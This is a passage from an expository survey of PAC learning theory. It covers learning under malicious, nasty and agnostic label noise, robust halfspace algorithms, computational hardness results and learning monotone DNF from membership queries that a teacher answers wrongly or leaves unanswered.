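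### Learning from positive examples alone

The error floor rises sharply if the learner sees only positive examples, as in the procedure that starts with every condition and deletes those that a positive example violates. Suppose there are n features and the concept requires exactly one of them, but the learner does not know which. Under the true distribution, some positive examples are animals that lack exactly one of the other features. At every opportunity, the adversary presents an animal that lacks only the required feature as a positive example.

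If each of the n − 1 legitimate kinds of animal has probability α/(n − 1), the adversary's kind blends in once

ε = (1 − ε) · α/(n − 1).

All n features then look equally dispensable. The learner must either accept animals that lack the required feature or reject some that it should accept. Kearns and Li conclude that, for lists of conditions, a learner with only positive examples cannot tolerate an exception rate of α/(n − 1) if it must succeed with high enough confidence. With ten features, the 5% teacher's errors rule out any guarantee of an error rate below about 47%, and with twenty features they rule out any guarantee at all.

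In this lower bound on error, the exception rate is multiplied by the number of features, whereas the seal argument gave the same bound for simple and complex classes. The adversary changes no more examples than before, but the learner no longer has the negative examples that would show which feature matters. Kearns and Li point out that the same bound holds when the errors are random label flips, because a negative example relabeled as positive can mislead the learner just as the adversary's examples do. Angluin and Laird's condition-by-condition test avoids this bound by using both positive and negative examples.

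### What a coin toss gains

The seal argument assumes that the learner's rule always gives the same answer for the same picture. A *randomised rule* can toss a coin each time. If it calls the seal a mammal half the time, its concept error is p/2 whichever concept is right. No other probability does better in the worst case, because answering "mammal" with probability q gives an error of (1 − q)p under one concept and qp under the other, and the larger of these is at least p/2. The floor falls to

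½ · ε/(1 − ε),

or 2.63% for the 5% teacher. The learner knows no more about the seal than it did before. It has replaced a gamble between an error of zero and one of 5.26% with a certain error halfway between them.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that a learner could approach this halved floor, but only with more examples than the domain has members, enough to practically memorise the answers. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, d, they reached 6/7 of the original floor, or 4.51% for the 5% teacher, using a method that required solving a hard combinatorial problem. They asked whether a sample of reasonable size could achieve the full halving. Blanc (2026) showed in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that on the order of d/α² examples are enough to bring the error within α of the halved floor.

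The learner doesn't know which examples the adversary supplied. Blanc's solution uses the exceptions that each candidate concept implies, which are the examples whose labels contradict it. If a candidate contradicts 50 labels out of 1,000, the learner's rule may have an average error of at most 25/950 on the other 950 examples. A rule that meets the corresponding limit for every candidate must meet it for the intended concept. The learner doesn't need to know the exception rate, because it can calculate each limit from the sample.

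To find such a rule, the algorithm keeps a weighted collection of candidate concepts that vote on each example. A fair coin toss decides ties. If two thirds of the weight is on "yes", the rule answers "yes" with a probability of at least 75%. The algorithm then finds the candidate whose limit the rule exceeds by the most, adds it to the collection and repeats. Each search finds the concept with the fewest disagreements on a reweighted sample, and about 1/α searches are enough. The method is fast whenever this search is fast, but for many classes the search is slow.

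Blanc shows that the learner can replace repeated coin tosses with a fixed rule of similar error unless some example, like the seal, makes up a noticeable share of the draws. When every picture is rare, the learner can toss the coin once for each picture and keep the answer, because the lucky and unlucky tosses average out. The 5.26% floor is therefore a poor guide to photo collections in which hardly any image appears twice.

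### An adversary who sees the sample first

In malicious noise, the adversary can add misleading examples but cannot choose which genuine ones to remove. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) lifts that restriction. Its adversary sees all n correctly labelled examples before choosing which to replace, and replaces εn on average.

This lets the adversary cause more error with the seal. If seals make up 2ε of all draws, or 10% with the 5% teacher, then about 100 of 1,000 examples are seals, all correctly labelled at first. The adversary reverses the labels of 50 of them. The learner again sees 50 seals with each label and cannot tell which of the two concepts is right, but a wrong choice now gives an error rate of 10%. The malicious adversary could not have balanced the labels of such a frequent picture, because about 95 correctly labelled seals would have remained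 against at most 50 or so false ones.

The rule with the fewest disagreements also matches this floor. The concept disagrees with at most the 50 altered examples, so the chosen rule disagrees with at most 50 examples in the altered sample. Restoring the original sample changes at most 50 examples, which adds at most 50 disagreements, for a total of at most 100 in 1,000, or 2ε. This is the inequality that limits concept error to 2ε + α, and here the adversary has produced its worst case.

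Tossing a coin for the seal would cut the error from 2ε to ε, but for years nobody knew whether a randomised rule could achieve ε in general. Blanc shows that the best possible error is ε if the learner knows the distribution of the examples and 3ε/2 if it does not.

| Adversary | Rule with one answer per example | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 5.26% | 2.63% |
| Nasty, distribution unknown to the learner | 10% | 7.5% |
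| Nasty, distribution known to the learner | 10% | 5% |

*Lowest concept error that a learner can guarantee with the 5% teacher, given unlimited examples and computing time.*

Knowing the distribution helps because it exposes tampering with the pictures. If seals make up 5% of the world but 8% of the sample, the adversary must have inserted about 3% of the sample as extra seals, whatever their labels are. Blanc's learner combines this evidence with the number of labels that contradict each candidate concept to estimate how many changes the adversary would have needed if that candidate were right. A collection of unlabelled pictures can stand in for a full description of the distribution, provided that nobody has tampered with it. These pictures lower an error that no number of labelled examples could reduce, whereas unlabelled data usually just saves the expense of labelling.

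### The price of computing time

These results rely mainly on the rule with the fewest disagreements, which Angluin and Laird proved can be hard to find when the rules are lists of conditions.

Kearns and Li compared the problem of learning lists of conditions with *set cover*, the problem of choosing sets that together contain every item and have the smallest total weight. Each negative example is an item, and a condition covers the negative examples that violate it. A condition's weight is the share of positive examples it would wrongly reject. A greedy method, which keeps adding the condition that excludes the most remaining negative examples relative to its weight, gives a fast learner that tolerates more errors than Valiant's. But Kearns and Li also proved that a fast learner that outputs a list and comes close to the limit α/(1 + α) would yield a better approximation for set cover than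 any they knew of.

They also found a way to make any fast learner slightly tolerant of malicious errors. If the learner needs m examples, they run it on many separate samples of size m until one happens to contain no errors, and test the resulting rules on further examples to find the good one. Blanc and colleagues give the tolerable error rate as on the order of (log m)/m. For the lists over ten features, with m = 312, that is about 1.8%, ignoring constants. At that rate, roughly one sample in 330 is free of errors, compared with one in nine million for the 5% teacher.

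### Halfspaces under attack

Efficient algorithms for halfspaces have come much closer to the limit, but only under assumptions about the genuine examples. Shen (2021) traces this progress in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*. The method of Kearns and Li needs no such assumptions and tolerates an exception rate of order α/d, where d is now the number of coordinates. A 2005 algorithm raised this to α/d^(1/4) for examples spread evenly over a sphere. Going from 100 coordinates to 10,000 divides the tolerable rate by 100 for the older method and by about 3 for the newer one. In 2009, researchers reduced the dependence on d to a logarithm, but the tolerable rate then shrank as α² on the sphere and as α³ for a much wider family of distributions.

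That wider family is the *isotropic log-concave* distributions, which have mean zero, the same variance in every direction and a density whose logarithm is concave. Gaussian distributions are the best-known members. In 2017, Awasthi, Balcan and Long reached a tolerable rate of order α for this family, which matches the limit up to a constant.

Their algorithm works in about log(1/α) phases, each of which has three steps:

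1. Keep only the examples in a narrow band around the current boundary. The band shrinks by half from one phase to the next, since a boundary that is nearly right makes its remaining errors close by.

2. Give each remaining example a weight between 0 and 1. An adversary can pull the boundary furthest with examples that lie far out in some direction, so the weights must keep the spread in every relevant direction about as small as genuine examples would make it. The total weight must also stay large enough that most examples still count.

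3. Find a new boundary, close to the old one, that fits the weighted examples best. The score penalises examples on the wrong side, and those on the right side that lie too close to the boundary.

The tolerable rate is proportional to α because the bands narrow. A band of width b contains roughly a fraction b of the genuine examples, but the adversary can put all of its examples inside it. The last band has a width of order α, so the genuine examples outnumber the adversary's there only if ε is a small enough multiple of α.

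Shen kept this algorithm and improved the analysis. The number of examples required grew as d³ in the earliest proofs and as d² in later ones. Shen's proof requires about d/α, up to logarithmic factors, which is close to what a learner needs when there are no errors. But the constant factor relating ε and α remains unspecified, so the theorem guarantees the student of the 5% teacher an error of some fixed multiple of 5%, which could be well above the floor of 5.26%.

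Shen proves the same guarantee for nasty noise, but lets the learner ask for a new sample in every phase, so the adversary has to corrupt each batch before seeing the next one. In the original model, the adversary sees the whole sample at once. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) works with a single batch and covers more complicated shapes than halfspaces. By Shen's reading, however, it tolerates only an exception rate of order α raised to some power above 1, so the permitted rate shrinks faster than the target error.

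Under a stronger assumption about the genuine examples, the target error need not depend on the exception rate. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) shows that an efficient algorithm can tolerate a constant exception rate when the distribution satisfies certain assumptions and there is a large margin around the boundary. This does not contradict the floor, because the floor's proof relies on a distribution in which two concepts differ only on one picture of exactly the right frequency. It is still unknown whether an efficient algorithm can tolerate rates close to one half under these conditions.

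### Is the nasty adversary worse for efficient learners?

These halfspace results came from analysing each kind of adversary separately. Until November 2025, no general theorem related the two kinds for learners with limited computing time. A nasty adversary can do everything a malicious one can, so a learner that tolerates nasty noise also tolerates malicious noise at the same rate. Blanc and colleagues studied the converse and found opposite answers for learners that must work under every distribution and learners built for a single one.

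**Every distribution.** Suppose an efficient algorithm learns a class to error α under malicious noise at rate ε, whatever the distribution of the examples. Then an efficient algorithm also learns the class under nasty noise at the same rate, with an error of at most

1.01 · (α(1 − ε) + ε).

If the original learner reaches the error floor for malicious noise, which is 5.26% with the 5% teacher, then ignoring the factor of 1.01, the formula gives 10%, the error floor for nasty noise.

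The proof treats a nasty change as a removal followed by an addition. A malicious adversary can also add examples, so only the removals are new. Removing some genuine examples has the same effect as drawing from a different distribution, and the learner works under every distribution, so its error is at most α on the share 1 − ε that remains. It may be wrong on all of the share ε that the adversary removed, so its total error is at most α(1 − ε) + ε.

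That argument covers an adversary who plans the changes before seeing the sample. Blanc and colleagues extend it to one who sees the sample first. They use Blanc and Gregory Valiant's theorem, from earlier in 2025, that a learner able to handle the first kind of adversary can be converted into one that handles the second. But the conversion made the required sample grow too fast as the permitted chance of failure shrank. The usual remedy is to split the data, train a rule on each part and test all the rules on a part held back. Blanc and colleagues give an example where this fails because an adversary who sees all the data can coordinate its changes across the parts. They instead use a method that produces many rules whose average error is reliably low, even though the rules are not independent.

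Blanc later proved that the added ε is unavoidable, even for randomised rules. The formula, applied to the malicious optimum of ½ · ε/(1 − ε), gives exactly the 3ε/2 in the table, without the factor of 1.01.

When the distribution is fixed, the gap between the rates of malicious and nasty noise that efficient algorithms can tolerate can be arbitrarily large. Blanc and colleagues show this for the case where all combinations of yes-or-no features are equally likely. For any number r, say 100, they construct a class and a rate ε such that an efficient algorithm learns the class to high accuracy under malicious noise at rate ε, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate ε/r. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

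Each concept in the class has a secret key. On one part of the domain, the labels are the bits of an encoded version of the key, with many examples for each bit. On the rest, the labels come from a function that looks random to anyone without the key. A learner can predict every label once it recovers the key, but until then it can only guess the labels on this second part.

A malicious adversary can add a false zero where the key has a one, but the true one also remains in the sample, so the learner can see from the contradiction that this position is unreliable. It can treat the position as blank, work out a short list of keys that fit the other positions, and test each key on the rest of the domain. A nasty adversary can replace the ones themselves. Because Blanc and colleagues chose a code with very few ones, this adversary needs only a few changes to turn the whole string into zeros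 and destroy all information about the key.

The argument for arbitrary distributions fails here because the learner relies on certain examples appearing in the sample, and under some distributions those examples never appear.

The malicious-noise learner for this class succeeds by using contradictory labels as evidence. In many other algorithms, contradictory labels cancel, so adding the same picture once as "mammal" and once as "not a mammal" does not change the output. This is true of any algorithm that codes the labels as +1 and −1 and uses only averages of the label multiplied by some function of the example.

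For these algorithms, the gap shrinks to a factor of two, even under a fixed distribution. If one of them tolerates malicious noise at rate ε, then for any constant c below 1/2, an efficient learner exists that tolerates nasty noise at rate cε with almost the same error. This holds because a malicious adversary can imitate each nasty replacement by adding two examples, one that contradicts the genuine example and cancels it, and the false example itself. An algorithm of this kind that tolerates slightly more than 10% malicious noise is therefore enough to handle the 5% teacher as a nasty adversary. Blanc and colleagues show, again assuming one-way functions exist, that no general conversion can improve on the factor of two.

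The classes that separate the two adversaries were built for that purpose from codes and cryptographic functions. It is an open question whether any class of more ordinary rules shows a similar gap.

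## Learning with no model of the errors, 1992 to 2026

The guarantees for random flips, Massart noise and adversaries each assume a model of how the teacher errs, but a learner often has no such model. *Agnostic learning* requires only that the labelled examples come independently from a single distribution. Blanc credits the idea to Haussler in 1992 and to Kearns, Schapire and Sellie in 1994.

These assumptions are too weak to guarantee a low error, because the labels might be random, so the guarantee is relative to the best rule in the class. Let τ be the lowest observed error of any rule in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a rule whose observed error is at most τ + α. If the class contains the intended concept, τ is at most the exception rate ε, so the benchmark for the 5% teacher is 5% or lower. τ may be larger than ε if the class is too simple to contain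 the concept, but the guarantee still holds.

This covers label flips at any rate, errors that the teacher repeats every time, and an opponent who relabels examples according to a plan fixed before the learner draws the sample. It does not cover an opponent who replaces the pictures, because that changes the distribution on which the learner would be tested.

### Why the exception rate counts twice

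Suppose the best rule has an observed error of 5% and a rival has 6%. If the errors are random flips and the best rule is the concept, the two rules disagree on only about 1.1% of examples, and nearly all the labels there agree with the concept. Without a model of the errors, the two rules may be wrong about entirely different examples, in which case they disagree on 11% of examples. In a sample of 3,000, that is about 330 examples, of which about 180 match the best rule and 150 match the rival. This difference of 30 has a standard deviation of about 18, so the rival makes as few errors as the best rule, or fewer, in roughly one sample in twenty.

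The exception rate sets the benchmark and also affects how easily chance can hide the difference between two rules. Two rules that each make few errors can disagree on only a few examples, so chance has less effect on the comparison.

To turn this into a bound, take a rule with observed error p. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, says that its error rate on n examples strays from p in a given direction by more than

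√(2pL/n) + 2L/(3n)

with probability at most e^(−L). Hoeffding's inequality, which served for random flips, gives √(L/(2n)) whatever the value of p. For a class of N rules, setting L = ln(2N/δ) makes Bernstein's limit hold for every comparison the proof needs. The argument then has three steps.

1. On the sample, the best rule's error is at most τ + √(2τL/n) + 2L/(3n).

2. The learner picks the rule with the fewest disagreements, so the sample error of its choice is no higher than that.

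3. The true observed error of its choice, x, exceeds the sample error by at most √(2xL/n) + 2L/(3n).

Together these give

x ≤ τ + √(2τL/n) + √(2xL/n) + 4L/(3n),

and solving for x shows that the excess x − τ is at most about 5.7√(τL/n) + 4.7L/n. For infinite classes, the VC dimension d replaces L, apart from logarithms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess error is of order

√(τd/n) + d/n.

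Hoeffding's inequality would have given a leading term of √(d/n). For τ = 0.05, d = 10 and n = 10,000, that term is 0.032, compared with 0.007 for the sharper bound. The learner's observed error would be around 8.2% under Hoeffding's inequality and 5.7% under the sharper bound, though the missing constants could change both figures considerably. The difference is larger when measured in examples, since reducing the leading term to 1% takes 100,000 examples with Hoeffding's inequality and 5,000 with the sharper bound.

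No learner can improve on the cruder rate for every value of τ at once. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2018), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, calculated the best possible learner's expected excess error on the least favourable distribution. When n is much larger than d, it is about 0.17√(d/n), or 0.5% in the example. That distribution consists of ten equally common pictures, each of which gets its more frequent label only about 51% of the time. The cruder rate therefore describes a teacher barely better than a coin toss rather than the 5% teacher.

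### Where the agnostic and error-free rates meet

The terms √(τd/n) and d/n are equal when τ = d/n, meaning that the best rule makes about d errors on the whole sample. With fewer errors, d/n is the larger term, and it is also the rate when every label is right. With ten dimensions and 10,000 examples, d/n is larger if τ is below 0.1%. For a teacher who stays at 5%, the terms are equal at 200 examples, and beyond that the errors determine how fast the learner improves.

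The sample size needed for an excess of α shows the same transition. It is of order τd/α² + d/α, which reduces to d/α when τ = 0. If τ is a fixed positive number, the 1/α² term dominates once α is smaller than τ. In the proof, the transition comes from the variance, which is zero for a rule that is never wrong because it has no disagreements in any sample.

### Choosing a rule from the class is not quite good enough

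The derivation ignored logarithmic factors, one of which matters. The rule with the fewest disagreements, also called the *empirical risk minimiser*, achieves the best possible rate when τ is a constant. For smaller τ, the best known bound on its excess had an extra factor of √ln(1/τ), and until 2024 nobody knew whether a better proof could remove that factor or whether the method itself caused it.

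Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, proved that this factor comes from the method. Any learner that must output a rule from the class loses the factor on some problem, however it picks the rule. The factor is about 1.7 at τ = 5% and 2.6 at τ = 0.1%.

The construction uses about d/τ pictures, or about 200 when d = 10 and τ is near 5%. Every picture has the label "yes", but every rule in the class labels exactly ten of them "no", so the learner can only choose which ten to get wrong. Ten of the pictures are slightly rarer than the others, and the best rule labels those ten "no".

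In 10,000 examples, a common picture turns up about 50 times, give or take 7. Suppose a rare one turns up 45 times on average. The learner's best strategy is to reject the ten pictures it has seen least often, but eight or nine of these will typically be common. There are about 1/τ times as many common pictures as rare ones, and the least-seen common pictures fall roughly √ln(1/τ) standard deviations below their average. If the difference in frequency is smaller than that, the learner can't reliably tell the rare pictures from these common ones. A learner allowed to choose a rule outside the class would answer "yes" to everything and never be wrong.

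The theorem applies when τ lies between some multiple of d·ln(n/d)/n and some constant, but the proof does not specify the multiple or the constant. At a 5% exception rate, the loss is modest in any case.

### Using rules that disagree

Hanneke and colleagues also gave an algorithm that avoids the extra factor. It works because the good candidate rules either are nearly identical or disagree in useful ways.

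If all the near-optimal rules make almost the same predictions, their sample errors rise and fall together by chance. Comparisons between them are then more reliable than the general bound suggests, and the rule with the fewest disagreements is good enough. If two near-optimal rules differ noticeably, exactly one of them is wrong wherever they differ. Suppose both have an observed error of 5% and they differ on 4% of examples. Their errors add up to 10 points, and 4 of those come from the examples where they differ. The other 6 come from examples that both get wrong, which are counted twice, so both are wrong on 3% of examples. Setting the disputed examples aside leaves 96% of the sample, on which either rule has an error of only 3.1%.

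The algorithm, called DisagreeingExperts, exploits this as follows.

1. Find two near-optimal rules that differ on many examples, set the disputed examples aside, and repeat on the rest with fresh data. Stop when no such pair remains or the error on the rest is small enough.

2. On a separate part of the sample, choose one rule for the undisputed examples and another for the disputed ones.

3. For a new example, check whether any of the pairs disagree about it, and apply the corresponding rule.

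The disputed region has probability of order τ, so only about τn examples fall in it. For the 5% teacher and n = 10,000, that is around 500. The excess error within the region may then be as high as √(10/500), or 14%. But only about 5% of draws fall in the region, so it adds at most about 0.7 percentage points to the total error, which is the target rate.

The proof covers values of τ from about ln⁹(n/d)·d/n up to a constant, above which the ordinary method already has the optimal rate. Because of the ninth power, the 5% teacher falls within this range only when the learner has more than 10¹⁵ examples per dimension, ignoring constants.

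### Closing the gap

The remaining cases were those with small τ. Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025), in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime*, combined several empirical risk minimisers into a learner with an error of at most 2.1τ plus terms of the optimal order. This bound has the optimal order when τ is at most a constant multiple of d/n, because the additional 1.1τ is then of no larger order than the unavoidable error. For the 5% teacher, 2.1τ is 10.5%. The paper left open whether the factor of 2.1 could be reduced to 1.

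*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, August 2026) gives a learner with an excess error of order √(τd/n) + d/n for every value of τ, which matches a lower bound that goes back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. The learner does not require τ or the permitted chance of failure as input. Its final rule gives a fixed answer for each example but may lie outside the class.

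The proof begins with an easier task, in which the learner sees n examples and all but one of their labels and must predict the missing one. Each possible sequence of n labels can be pictured as a corner of an n-dimensional cube. Hiding one label leaves two possible corners, joined by an edge, and a prediction method chooses one end of each edge. If each label in a sequence is hidden in turn, the number of mistakes is the number of edges at that sequence's corner where the method chose the other end.

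The hard part is choosing ends so that no corner loses many more edges than the number of labels the best rule gets wrong there. Long's earlier method kept the losses within 15 times that number plus a multiple of d, which led to guarantees of a multiple of τ. Mathiasen and colleagues reduce the factor to 1. For each edge, they fit a rule to a random half of the labels, leaving out the hidden one. The edge's two corners differ only in the hidden label, so the fitted rule is the same for both and predicts that label correctly for exactly one of them. Averaging over all the random halves divides each edge between its ends in suitable proportions, and a classical matching theorem turns these proportions into a choice of one end per edge. The full learner averages predictors trained on successively larger parts of the sample, then uses held-out examples to set the threshold for answering "yes".

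The constant in the theorem is 7 × 10⁸. With ten dimensions, the 5% teacher and 95% confidence, the guaranteed excess falls to 1% only after about 3 × 10²¹ examples. Proofs of this kind rarely have optimized constants, so the algorithm may do far better, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to the usual method at n = 10,000. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) similarly combines leave-one-out predictions with a chosen threshold, but for rules that are undefined on some examples.

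### When the worst case is too pessimistic

If a teacher always gives the same wrong answer about the same picture, the learner can memorise each label it sees. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether this makes learning easier depends on the *diameter* K of the class, the largest number of examples on which two of its rules can differ. If K is finite, the sample size needed grows only as 1/α, multiplied by K^(1/3)·d^(2/3) and some logarithms. An earlier bound had K in place of K^(1/3)·d^(2/3). If K is infinite, as it is for halfspaces, the sample size grows at least as fast as 1/α².

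Memorising fails in the second case because the difficulty lies in the examples the learner has not seen. For example, someone might fix the labels of a vast number of rare pictures in advance by tossing a slightly biased coin for each. One rule labels every picture "yes" and another labels every picture "no". The labels never change, but any one picture is unlikely to come up twice, so the labels look like fresh coin tosses to the learner. To choose the better rule, it must still work out the direction of the bias from a limited sample.

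The position of the exceptions can help more than their consistency. Hendel and Feder (2024), in *Error Exponent in Agnostic PAC Learning*, consider classes in which any small change to the best rule only adds mistakes. In an example adapted from theirs, animals weigh between 0 and 100 kg, spread evenly, and the label is "yes" from 50 to 90 kg. The class contains only rules of the form "heavier than w kilograms". The best choice is w = 50, which is wrong about the heaviest 10%. These exceptions are far from the boundary, so moving it slightly doesn't fix them.

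Under this condition and some milder ones, the chance that the excess error is above a small α shrinks roughly as e^(−nα/4), the same exponent as in the standard error-free bound. The standard agnostic bound has e^(−nα²/32), so at α = 1% the exponents differ by a factor of 800. The improvement applies only in the limit of large samples, and the learner can't check the condition without already knowing a lot about where the exceptions are.

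### What it means for the intended concept

One objection to all these bounds is that they limit observed error, which is disagreement with the teacher's labels, while the student wants to learn the concept itself. If the teacher is wrong on 5% of examples, a student with an observed error of 5.7% could still be wrong about the concept on up to 10.7%.

How serious this is depends on facts that the agnostic learner does not assume. If the unusual labels are correct, as with the platypus, observed error is the right measure. If the errors are random flips and the class contains the concept, an excess of 0.7 percentage points in observed error means a concept error of about 0.8%. The concept error can approach twice the exception rate only when the errors follow an unfavourable pattern, and then no other learner that gives a fixed answer for each example can guarantee better.

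Blanc shows that a randomised rule can halve this floor to ε, as it can against a nasty adversary when the learner knows the distribution. The method requires more examples, on the order of d/α⁴ up to logarithmic factors. It is connected to *multiaccuracy*, a condition from research on algorithmic fairness. With "yes" written as +1 and "no" as −1, a randomised rule is multiaccurate if its average agreement with each rule in the class matches the teacher's. The intended concept is one of those rules, so the learner disagrees with it exactly as often as the teacher does, which is ε, without needing to know which rule it is.

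Blanc also proves that no single algorithm can reach the lowest possible error for both this kind of noise and malicious noise. The randomised learner built for malicious noise guarantees an error of 3ε/2 under the first kind, as it does against a nasty adversary.

### The cost of computing without assumptions

Computing time is a harder problem. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be hard even for lists of conditions. For halfspaces, *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) gives strong evidence that letting the learner use another kind of rule does not remove the difficulty. If certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices are as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error noticeably below 50%, even when the best halfspace has an error that tends to zero as the number of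 coordinates grows.

The proof uses examples that lie in thin parallel layers, evenly spaced along a secret direction, with positive and negative layers alternating. Nobody can efficiently distinguish these examples from Gaussian ones with random labels without knowing the direction. A polynomial that changes sign between layers still gets almost every label right, except in layers far from the centre, where few examples lie. Treating each product of coordinates in the polynomial as a new coordinate turns the polynomial into a halfspace in a larger space. An efficient learner that did noticeably better than guessing would therefore distinguish the layered examples from the Gaussian ones, which would solve the lattice problems.

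Halfspaces are easy to learn when the error rate τ is zero, and Tiegel notes that they remain easy up to a rate of about (log M)/M, where M is the number of coordinates. At that rate, Kearns and Li's method of trying samples until one contains no errors is still fast enough. With 1,000 coordinates, the limit is about 0.7%, ignoring constants, which is well below the teacher's 5%.

Restricting the examples to a Gaussian distribution helps less than one might expect. An algorithm from 2008 reaches τ + α in time M raised to a power of order 1/α². This is polynomial for any fixed α, but the exponent is on the order of 100 for α = 10% and 10,000 for α = 1%. Tiegel shows that, under the same lattice assumption, no algorithm can do much better. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion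 from the hardness of a related problem, Learning with Errors. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) studies boundaries that pass through the centre, for which efficient algorithms come within α of the best error if the noise is of Massart's type.

Despite these results, efficient algorithms can keep the error within a constant multiple of τ for some well-behaved distributions. The efficient guarantee for Massart noise also applies if there is a limit on how often the teacher errs on any one kind of example. If the learner knows only the average error rate, it has no such guarantee, and the lattice results suggest that no efficient method can offer one for arbitrary distributions in many dimensions.

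## Wrong answers to a learner's questions, from 1994 on

In the models so far, the learner has no control over which examples it receives. A learner that can choose examples and ask about them can find some rules far faster. But it relies on individual answers, so one wrong answer can do more damage than one wrong label in a large sample.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) described several kinds of question a learner can ask to find a concept exactly. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a chosen example belongs to the concept. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, an example on which the rule is wrong.

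Much of the work on wrong answers concerns *monotone DNF* rules, such as "dangerous if venomous, or if large and carnivorous". Such a rule lists combinations of features, any one of which is enough for a "yes", and it can require features but not forbid them. No algorithm can learn all such rules in polynomial time from equivalence queries alone, but an algorithm can if it also uses membership queries that are answered correctly.

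Suppose the learner knows that some large, striped, carnivorous, nocturnal animal is dangerous. The learner asks whether the animal would still be dangerous without stripes, and when the teacher answers "yes", it drops "striped". It drops "nocturnal" in the same way. The teacher answers "no" for a small carnivore and for a large herbivore, so the learner adds the combination "large and carnivorous" to its rule and asks for another counterexample.

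### Why asking again does not help

If the teacher wrongly answered "no" about stripes, the learner's combination would be too narrow. A wrong "yes" about the small carnivore would make the learner drop "large" and count house cats as dangerous.

In Sakakibara's 1991 model, wrong answers are independent slips, so the learner can repeat a question and take the majority answer. If errors are *persistent*, the teacher repeats the same wrong answer, and the learner has to ask about related examples instead. For example, under a monotone rule, removing a feature can never make a harmless animal dangerous. If the teacher calls a striped animal harmless and the same animal without stripes dangerous, at least one of the answers must be wrong.

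Most of this work assumes that equivalence queries still get correct answers, which seems odd if the same teacher answers both kinds of question. In *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, Angluin and Slonim (1994) justify the assumption with a learner that predicts events and consults a fallible expert between predictions. The events show which predictions were wrong, and each wrong prediction serves as a counterexample, so a limit on the number of counterexamples is also a mistake bound.

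### Answers that go missing by chance

Angluin and Slonim's teacher answers some questions with "I don't know" and the rest correctly. Each possible example has probability p of getting "I don't know", and the outcome is fixed once and for all. An adversary may choose the counterexamples but cannot foresee which examples will get that answer.

When p is at most one half, the learner removes features one at a time, as before, until no removal gets a "yes". It then adds the remaining combination to its rule, along with every combination the teacher was silent about. Some of these additions may be wrong, but the learner deletes them when later counterexamples reveal the errors.

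This procedure misses a true combination only if at least two unnecessary features remain and the teacher is silent about removing each of them. Adding up the chances of this over the whole search gives at most

p² + p³ + p⁴ + … = p²/(1 − p).

If the teacher is silent about half of all examples, an attempt fails at most half the time, so the learner needs at most two attempts per combination on average. With n features and m combinations in the concept, the expected number of questions is of order mn². If the teacher is silent about 5% of examples, an attempt fails less than 0.3% of the time.

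If the teacher is silent more often, the learner must try removing several features at once. At p = 99%, Angluin and Slonim's formula has it remove up to nine at once, and their bound grows as n¹⁰. Bshouty and Eiron (2002), in *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher that Almost Does Not Answer Membership*, found an algorithm whose exponent does not grow with p. The conference version of their paper gives an expected number of questions of order (mn/(1 − p))², so silence about 99% of examples multiplies the bound by 10,000, whatever the number of features. Goldman and Mathais, in *Learning k-term DNF Formulas with an Incomplete Oracle*, extended the model to rules that can also require features to be absent, if the number of combinations is limited.

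Angluin and Slonim's method also works if the teacher wrongly answers "no" instead of staying silent, because the learner can treat every "no" as a possible "I don't know". False "yes" answers are harder to handle. The learner keeps removing features as long as the teacher answers "yes", so a few false answers can make it remove several features that belong to the true combination.

### An adversary with a limited number of wrong answers

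If an adversary chooses where the teacher is silent, even a small share of silences can defeat every efficient learner. Angluin and Slonim describe an adversary who refuses all questions about examples that have two particular features, which make up a quarter of all possible examples. If every combination in the concept requires both features, the remaining answers are useless, and the learner must rely on equivalence queries alone. An adversary who can silence the teacher on at most 5% of possible examples can do the same with five features, because only one example in 32 has all five.

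*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) limits the number of bad answers rather than their proportion. It combines two conference papers from 1994, one of them Angluin and Kriķis's *Learning with Malicious Membership Queries and Exceptions*. An adversary picks at most k examples, about which the teacher is always silent in one model and always wrong in the other. The learner's running time may grow polynomially with k.

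When the teacher lies, the learner relies on counterexamples, which are always correct. It stores each one and checks the list before asking a question. If one counterexample was a large, striped carnivore that was harmless, the learner already knows that a striped carnivore of any size is harmless and does not ask. Every harmless counterexample corrects at least one earlier false "yes".

A false "no" can create more work for the learner than a false "yes". A false "yes" can produce only one spurious combination, the one in the question. After a false "no" about an animal, adding any one of its missing features can produce a combination that looks minimal, so there may be up to n spurious combinations. The learner may have to find each of them before its rule is right.

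| Teacher's answers | Membership queries, at most | Counterexamples, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Silent about k examples | n(m + k) = 300 | m + k = 15 |
| Wrong about k examples | ½n(n + 1)(m + nk) = 43,050 | m + (n + 1)k = 215 |

*Learning a monotone DNF rule with n = 20 features, m = 5 combinations and k = 10 bad answers.*

If the learner is predicting events, the last column is a mistake bound. Each unanswered question adds at most one wrong prediction, while each wrong answer can add up to n + 1, or 21 with twenty features.

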